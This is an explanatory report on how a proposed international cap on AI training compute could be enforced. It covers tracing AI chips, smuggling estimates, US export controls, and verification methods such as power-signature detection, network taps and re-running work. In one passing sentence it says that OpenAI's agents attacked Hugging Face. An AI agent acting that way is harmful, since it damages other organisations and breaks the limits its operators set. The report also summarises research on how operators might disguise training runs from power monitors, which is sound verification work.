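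Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, and its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they put the total gain from all improvements at perhaps 20-fold. At about 10²² FLOP, the scale they assume for notable models of 2023, the gain is 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

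This protects the limit from home computers only a little, because a home computer running for two years does roughly 10²² FLOP, which is the scale where the gains were large. With *g* at 2.1, the simple calculation gives 3.7 years until one H100 is enough, and five to seven years for a home computer.

More importantly, a cap on training could achieve some of what a research ban would, without anyone having to monitor researchers. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and much of the measured progress may have come from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale. If a treaty stops that growth, much of the progress may stop too. Researchers might also fail to recognise an advance as important as the transformer, because its advantage would look modest in small experiments.

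Relying on this would be unwise. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the results for large models are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. The researchers also did no experiments on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of recent progress, and a cap on large runs would not stop people from improving data.

### Restricting research or watching smaller machines

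If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, enforcers can lower the thresholds to match. With a tenfold fall each year, the ceiling would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years to stop the same capabilities, and the hardware limit from 16 chips to about a sixth of one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that trying would not be morally desirable.

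The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress, so the draft restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this and consider such bans a bad idea in most fields. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so the state would have far fewer people to watch than if it monitored home computers. But a research ban restricts what people may study, publish and teach, even if they own no chips.

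MIRI's halt could last for decades. For a home computer to remain insufficient for 20 years, algorithmic progress could reduce the compute needed by a factor of at most 48 to 160 in that time, again assuming that danger starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a *g* of 1.2 to 1.3, compared with an estimated 3 or more today. If the buffer is a hundredfold, *g* could be as high as 1.5 or 1.6. The ban could therefore allow some progress, but it would have to prevent most of what now occurs.

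Progress in hardware would also have to slow. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, to mean a 32-fold gain over ten years. At that rate, home computers would close the 48- to 160-fold gap in 11 to 15 years even if algorithms didn't improve. The draft therefore restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might have to extend to consumer hardware.

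Sudden jumps in efficiency are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which would lower the limit from 16 chips to about two. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at around 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, which would lower it to a fifth of a chip. One leaked discovery could therefore weaken the limit as much as several years of ordinary progress, so some pressure to watch small machines would remain even under a research ban. If enforcers suspected a secret discovery of this kind, they would have a strong argument for lowering the hardware limit immediately.

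### Models already released

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the great powers to scrap dozens they already had. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. But an open-weight model would be harder to eliminate than a battleship, because nobody knows who has copies.

Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using models that have already been released, so their draft leaves those models in use and caps post-training to prevent large modifications. Their plan therefore depends on stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. They made that judgement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it becomes less secure with each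 new generation of models.

If the world stopped too late, enforcers would have to limit running copies of models as well as training, which is much more intrusive. A model with 90 billion weights, whose training run would have been right at the draft's ceiling, takes up about 180 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits in the memory of three H100s, so a person could run a copy on equipment they never had to declare.

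There are also far more answers to check than training runs. The compute for one 10²⁴ FLOP training run would produce about 11 billion answers of 500 word-pieces each from the same model. An inspector can approve a training run once, before it begins, but a model keeps producing answers for as long as it is used.

A training run can break the rules simply by being too large, which inspectors can establish from the number of chips and how long they ran, although under the draft they would also review the code and data of permitted runs. A model's answer breaks the rules only because of its content. A request for help with a virus might come from a doctor or a terrorist, and the chips do much the same arithmetic either way, so somebody, or some software, has to read what people ask and what the model replies. AI companies already do this to catch users who want to make biological weapons, but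 Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is. It doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, and to include them the enforcers would need access to private computers.

Scher and colleagues therefore have a reason to want a low limit on training even if they turn out to be overcautious about the danger. Too low a limit would deprive the world of some useful models, but too high a limit could leave a dangerous model in circulation, which could then be controlled only by surveillance of everyone who might run it.

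### The case against counting FLOP

Critics can fairly object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, substantially outperforms GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge, although both took the same compute to train. A single threshold would have treated the two models alike. It would also treat a medical model like a general-purpose one of the same size, although the draft lets officials exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses they consider safe.

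A FLOP count can also miss much of the compute that goes into a model. When a developer distils a teacher model into a smaller one, people usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, which seems to leave out the compute a teacher uses when it only generates training text. Monitoring would help with this above 10²² FLOP, because inspectors see the training data and allow only approved techniques, but smaller runs are not monitored.

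Developers can also improve a finished model without training it further, for instance with better prompts, and the draft doesn't count this as training. Reasoning models also do better when they compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI's table includes an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. If more of a model's ability comes from how people run it, a cap on training will control less of that ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may already be happening.

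Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing it afterwards is too late if the finished model is already dangerous or somebody has stolen a copy. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and two hostile governments can agree on how to count FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Because the limit was a simple number, the parties didn't have to argue about what made a test too dangerous.

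This reply seems right for a cautious limit that officials revise often. It gives no reason to think that a run just below the ceiling is safe, or that the same ceiling will still make sense a few years later. The draft would have officials test models from the monitored range and adjust the thresholds accordingly. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the thresholds at once for up to 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that. If either refused, the old ceiling would return while the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling.

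## Finding the world's AI chips

Enforcers can apply a hardware limit only to chips they have located. Future chips will be the easiest to track, because almost all of them will come from the same few factories. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and those whose owners hide them are the hardest to find.

### Starting at the factory

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but other companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print these processors' circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, a very fast memory that AI chips also need. A country that wanted a hidden supply of chips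 would have to secretly reproduce most of this supply chain.

Under the MIRI draft, monitoring begins at the plants that make the processors and memory, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are installed at a declared site. A plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. A chip's function is harder to identify from the outside, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

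The draft agreement is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but each sale of the machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

The United States already uses these bottlenecks for its own export controls. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a rule that revised the controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the companies that make and package chips. These companies must now presume that an advanced processor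 is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can prove otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule in November left them fewer ways to prove otherwise when the US government hasn't cleared the chip's designer.

China's own chip industry weakens this method. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing power and data transfer, although major bottlenecks remained. If China could eventually make everything itself, no foreign company's records would show how many chips it had. The United States would then depend on inspectors inside Chinese plants, and would lose access to those plants if China left the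 agreement.

### Tracing and declaring existing chips

To find chips already sold, the authorities would first collect the past few years' sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues expect these records to reveal even classified government projects, because such projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records.

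Owners would also have to declare their chips, and each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its covered chip clusters, those above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, so that an owner couldn't report it broken and repair it later.

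Sales records and declarations are most useful together. If the records show that a company bought 4,000 chips but it has declared only 3,000, inspectors know to ask the company about the other 1,000. If it has resold them, the inspectors can then question the buyer.

Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly keep their chips where they are, with monitoring added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger monitored facilities. The owners would keep legal ownership of their chips and could use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do with rented ones. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity, and the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, provided it paid the owners. Scher and colleagues don't consider the move overly onerous, but it might be for a hospital that keeps its patients' records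 on its own machines.

The draft sets no maximum number of monitored sites, but for comparison the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

### Searching for undeclared chips

Some owners will not declare their chips, and the best way to find those chips depends on how many an owner has. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate search methods for a government searching its own territory, by number of H100-equivalents. "Strong" means very useful, and "partial" means somewhat useful but unreliable.

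| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | – |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | – |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Partial | – | – | – |
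| Power monitoring | Partial | – | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | – |
| Storage and compensation schemes | – | Partial | Strong | Strong | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Partial | Strong | Strong | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | Strong | Strong | – |
| Location tracking through firmware | – | – | Partial | Partial | – |

A site with 10,000 chips is hard to hide because satellites can detect its large footprint, its electrical substations and the large amount of waste heat it produces. One H100 uses 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that such a site needs.

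Sixteen chips fit in an ordinary room, so finding a group that small would require police work. Officers would pose as chip buyers or sellers, watch repair shops and smuggling networks, and interview technicians who install cooling equipment. The authorities could also add location tracking to the chips' firmware (their built-in software) by bundling it with security updates. But an owner could decline the update, and a capable state could probably defeat the tracking.

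A government has fewer options when it wants to check on another country. It can't easily run sting operations there, because they would violate that country's sovereignty. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, supply records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors. But the reports come from the state under suspicion, and much of the rest depends on people inside that state who are willing to talk.

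For a single H100, they propose no method at all, either at home or abroad.

### The timetable

The search would start with the largest clusters because they can break the training limit soonest. The table compares Scher and colleagues' deadlines with the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach that limit.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time for the smallest to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
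|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28 hours |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Over 16 | 2 years |

On day 1, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Over the following days they would question server vendors and the people who build and maintain data centres. Foreign inspectors would look into every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants that might conceal a data centre. By day 100 the search would extend to AI start-ups and research organisations. Finding the remaining clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would take until year 2.

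Most chips would be monitored early because most are in a few very large facilities, but most clusters would take much longer to find. The main text of the draft agreement gives countries only 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters. The two years given in its appendix seem more realistic for small clusters.

Only the smallest clusters in each group have deadlines that fall before they could reach the ceiling. A cluster of 9,000 chips could reach the ceiling in about 31 hours, but inspectors would have until day 10 to find it. The plan therefore depends on work done in advance. Scher and colleagues say governments should be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 chips on their own territory before the agreement takes effect. They also accept that a staged search would give a dishonest state more time to hide its chips.

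### Why track chips rather than data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, argues against relying on a search for the buildings that house the chips. It calculates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a load of this size wouldn't stand out. Computing per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, which cuts the power needed for the same amount of computing to a tenth in five years. Spreading the work over many small sites makes it even harder to detect.

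Searching buildings would also mean entering many that have nothing to do with AI. Over 80% of the electricity data centres use goes to non-AI work, and some data centres run classified government networks that no state wants foreigners to see. Inspectors who got in would still be looking for AI chips.

AI chips all come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart would have enforcers count the chips at a known starting point and track them from there. They also want enforcers to monitor data centres, which they think may be enough for a government that only has to regulate its own companies.

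This seems right for new chips, but for existing ones the starting count depends on sales records and declarations. MIRI's two documents also differ on how easy it would be to find hidden clusters. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it had them, while the later draft would have every cluster above 1,000 chips under monitoring by day 10. Both can be true only if the state helps with the search.

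### How many chips go missing now

The best evidence on leakage comes from American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Smugglers don't disclose their sales, so researchers have estimated the scale of the trade in several ways.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, used public evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little was known about the smuggling.

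Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China over the whole period through 2025. Indictments and investigative journalism point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, equal to about a quarter of the computing capacity China got from legal purchases and its own factories. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all computing capacity in China. Scher and colleagues had guessed 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

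Sales and trade records provide other evidence of smuggling. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times investigation, based on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge, which found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled in three months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 107,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of each server. The gap is weaker evidence than an indictment because the two countries may count some shipments differently, but it doesn't depend on anyone having been caught.

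Leakage under a treaty could differ from these figures. At present the United States is trying to keep chips from China, which wants them and has no reason to help. If China supported the limit, it would police its own smugglers. But if it wanted a secret AI project, it would already have a stock of chips that are missing from ordinary sales records.

### Enforcement in 2026

Enforcement of American export controls has also been weak. CNAS (2025) reports that the enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, has fallen in real terms, even though the agency took on far more work in 2022. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, June 2026) reports that officials worried Chinese firms had acquired banned chips through subsidiaries abroad.

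Politics has also hindered enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), President Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump himself suggested Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

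The government put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, later in November. HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* says this bars American chipmakers from dealing with the company. But Chris McGuire says in Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) that the listing changes nothing because the Commerce Department left out the key provision.

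The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, is more ambitious. It covers chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a calculation that this amount is about 750 H100s, nearly 50 times MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster. Linked data centres count as one. The same limits apply to customers from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

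Exporters must now find out about their customers' customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns the companies it serves, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as well.

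Other governments are beginning to help. Malaysia's trade minister says that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, a small-scale version of the declarations in the MIRI draft. In the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. But the list of signatories in VOA (2026) includes neither Taiwan, where TSMC is based, nor the Netherlands, where ASML is based. China has called the November rule "economic coercion", so for now the United States and China, which would have to run MIRI's agreement together, disagree about the search for chips.

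### What a 1% gap would mean

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A search that found 99% of that total would miss 220,000, and the stock has grown since then.

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 220,000 H100-equivalents working together would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about an hour and a quarter, and in two years they could do 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 14,000 times the ceiling. Just 16 chips could reach the ceiling in two years. To rule that out, a search would have to account for all but a millionth of the world's stock, which no plausible search could do.

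The missing chips are much less dangerous if they belong to thousands of unconnected owners than if one government controls them all. At the power use that Scher and Thiergart give, 220,000 H100s in one place would draw about 260 megawatts, and satellites would probably reveal a site that large. The search is therefore better at preventing a large secret data centre than at preventing every violation. The low ceiling is useful partly because small violations may not be dangerous yet.

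### Who is watched

Most of the people monitored at this step work in the chip trade, for chipmakers, server companies, data-centre operators, resellers and repair shops. Start-ups and universities that own clusters would also be monitored, and power companies would supply records about their largest customers. For most of these firms the burden would be paperwork and occasional inspections, much as it is for companies that handle dangerous chemicals.

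Informants outside the industry could also help with the search. Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders present reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. This might well work, since even a secret state project needs many staff. It would also encourage people to report on colleagues and neighbours, some of whom would be innocent.

Most households are unaffected while the limit is 16 chips. Under the draft, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and, by design, do not have to register every chip. That would change if consumer hardware became good enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people could pool gaming chips for a large training run, preventing such a run could cause major privacy problems, although they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large pool.

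If officials lowered the limit to a single H100, power records would be little help, because the chip uses only about as much electricity as one home. Officials would need shops' customer lists and, when a buyer denied still having the chip, a way to search the buyer's house.

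## Checking what the chips are used for

Once a country has declared a data centre, inspectors know how many chips it holds but not what the chips are doing. Suppose a company declares a site with 10,000 H100s, which would draw about 12 megawatts. An inspector comes to check the company's claim that all of the chips run a chatbot and none train new models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks this task into four claims: the company did the work it declared, the rules allow that work, the chips did nothing else, and the company has no other chips. A cheater will target the weakest check, so a very good test of one claim can't make up for a poor test of another. Checking the last claim depends on the search for undeclared chips, so the inspector at the site works on the other three.

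### Cameras and power meters

The inspector counts the chips, compares their serial numbers with the register, and checks the building against its floor plans in case a hidden room holds more. Seals on the server cabinets and tamper-evident cameras then help show that nobody removes or swaps chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately if countries let them in. The company reveals the layout of its building and the movements of its staff, but nothing about its customers. The inspector still doesn't know what the chips compute, because a chatbot and a banned training run look the same from outside the cabinet.

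An electricity meter can help show whether a site's chips are training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chatbot requests start and finish at different times, so they produce no steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre and looked for this cycle. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If each observation lasts five minutes, that is about three false alarms a day at every site.

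The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work between exchanges widely. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a whole day's readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. These results come from simulated power data. Other machinery with a one-second cycle would also set off the alarm.

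A sensor on each chip can be more precise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The detector was trained only on the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training slipped between stretches of inference, typically within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 probes would give about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a real training run would probably set off many probes at once.

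The detector's weak point is the recording it learns from. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The inspector would have no warning, because the detector would raise no alarm during declared work and would still catch undisguised training. So the inspector has to be sure that the chip is doing only permitted work during the recording, which is what the detector is supposed to establish.

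Power readings are also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy each operation uses depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, how precisely it stores them, and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheating operator can do the declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these effects on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector could not use total energy to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format.) Under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the figure falls to 5.9%.

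A 5.9% margin would be impressive for most purposes, but at the example site it equals the work of 590 chips, which could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about 20 days.

### Watching or narrowing the network

The inspector could instead look at what the chips send each other. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic, but only a sample of it, because a link between servers may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

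Taps also expose pieces of the model and customers' messages, which pass through the network. If the company encrypts this traffic, the tap is useless until the company shares the key. The company might reasonably fear that the tap is meant to spy on it or sabotage its machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve a simple design and then take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody has added anything.

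Limiting the network's capacity is less intrusive because nobody has to read the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but a very slow link to everything else. Suppose the link carries one megabyte a second, enough for 250,000 word-pieces of text at four bytes each. Training a model with 90 billion weights across several groups could mean exchanging 180 gigabytes at every step, which would take 50 hours over that link.

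The weakness here is that MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough for a group of 128 chips to reach in about 90 days without outside help. Groups of 16 would need two years, but splitting a data centre into such small groups would make it harder to run the largest models. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit further.

### Re-running a sample

The inspector can repeat some of the company's work to check whether it did what it declared. The company keeps a record of each prompt, the model that answered it and the answer. The inspector picks some records at random and runs the prompts again on trusted chips. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one false record. For a declared training run, the company would save copies of the model at intervals, and the inspector would repeat the training between two consecutive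 copies.

Repeating a thousandth of the site's work would take only about ten chips, but fraud is a harder problem. A company could join records from different training runs, or pad its code with calculations that it never performs, which would free chip time for something else. Baker and colleagues list defences, such as putting the training data in a random order and checking that the model has memorised its most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. Even if the company is honest, a re-run may not match its records exactly, because chips can produce slightly different results each time.

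### Asking the chip

A chip could also report on itself, which would reveal more about what it does than any other method. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job, stating the code, data and model involved. Chips could also help to prove where they are by responding to signals from servers around the world, since a chip that answers a server quickly enough must be near it.

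The inspector would be trusting hardware that the suspect owns and may have designed. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip in 2020 despite its high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing the world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the same price would cost $660 billion.

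### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with three that rely on people. They describe the result as six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it could expose | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Models, code and data, unless the chip protects them | Versions exist but are probably hackable; might mean replacing millions of chips |
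| Network taps | Traffic between chips | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Little from the sensors, but re-runs need models and data | Needs research; possibly one sensor per chip, so millions |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know | Nearly ready and fairly cheap |
| Staff interviews | Whatever staff reveal | Nearly ready and fairly cheap |
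| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

The checks that rely on people work because large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. But a government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal team, and AI systems may soon do much of the engineering.

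Researchers expect the technical layers to take several years to develop. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure add-on processors, which would buy about 137 H100 chips.

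The RAND layers are also less ambitious than MIRI's agreement. Baker and colleagues want to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking for smaller ones would be more intrusive. A thousand chips can break MIRI's ceiling in 12 days, so even if all six layers worked as intended, they might miss much of what MIRI wants to ban.

### Harmless and harmful use

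A power meter can help tell training from inference because the two differ physically. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electric current with 97% accuracy, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from the chips' own monitoring software. But Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against the most effective way of disguising training.

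No similar physical difference separates harmless inference from harmful inference, because only the words differ.

Reinforcement learning makes even training and inference harder to tell apart. A model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the better ones. Suppose the developer keeps one attempt in 16. Writing all 16 takes 32 operations per weight for each word-piece in an attempt, and training on the one kept takes six. About 84% of the computing is therefore inference, although all of it serves to train the model.

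A company could run the model's attempts at the example site, where they would look like chatbot traffic, and train the model at a smaller site. One clue would be new versions of the model arriving at regular intervals, because each round of attempts should come from the improved model. Re-running the training would be a less reliable check than usual, because the model produces its own training data during training and the inspector can't insist that the data be in random order.

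### Reading the conversations

To enforce a ban on certain uses of AI, inspectors would have to check the text going into and out of the AI. If a chatbot had 100 million users who each held ten conversations a day, it would handle a billion conversations daily. Re-running one in a thousand would give inspectors a million private conversations a day, including people's questions about their illnesses, divorces and employers.

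Yet this sample would be nearly useless for finding a rare criminal. Someone who had 50 conversations about building a weapon would have a 5% chance of having any of them sampled. Random sampling can show that a company is running the model it declared, because a large fraud affects many records. To find a few dangerous users, the software has to scan every conversation. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, human reviewers would receive 100,000 innocent conversations a day.

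AI companies already hold their users' conversations, but an international inspection system would give foreign officials a reason to see them too, and would need to store them long enough to check them. A limit on training avoids most of this, because inspectors don't need to know what each user said.

### Answering a question without showing the data

Several technologies could let an inspector learn one fact about a model or a set of messages without seeing anything else. In confidential computing, the company supplies its model in encrypted form and the inspector supplies an encrypted test. The chip decrypts both inside a protected area, runs a program that both sides have approved, and issues a signed result. The inspector might learn that a model failed a test on chemical weapons without seeing the model's weights or revealing the questions to the company.

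The two sides could also build a small data centre that both trust. The inspector would provide and guard the computers, and the company would control the room around them, so it could block radio signals, search people as they left, and let only a short result out. Harack and colleagues include a shared data centre like this in their plan, along with special verification hardware at the inspected sites. The inspector would not have to trust the suspect's chips, but both countries would have to agree on every computer, cable and guard.

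Under either method, someone must still decide which questions are acceptable. A perfectly secure device could report, with a yes or no, whether a training run exceeded the limit or whether a user has criticised the government, without leaking any messages. Privacy therefore depends on who approves the programs and on how many questions inspectors may ask, since many short answers together can reveal a great deal.

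Some of this equipment now exists on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test AI models in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that makes privacy software. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to check and repeat the work of a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. These are the builders' own accounts, and a rack is far smaller than a site with 10,000 chips.

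*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum, calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. Cooperation at this stage is useful because neither government is likely to trust a sealed device that the other designed alone.

### How it compares with nuclear inspections

There are around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, somewhat fewer than the 700 or so nuclear facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at each data centre around the clock would take about 5,000 people, assuming each post needs five.

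One sensor for each of 22 million H100-equivalents would cost $22 billion, assuming each sensor costs $1,000 to make and install. One for every eight would cost $2.75 billion. Even the larger total is about 3% of the $660 billion it would cost to replace the chips, so expense alone probably wouldn't prevent monitoring.

Much of the IAEA's practice would carry over to inspecting AI chips. The agency uses tamper-evident cameras and checks building designs, and host-country officials accompany its inspectors. It has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so AI inspectors might depend on those agencies too.

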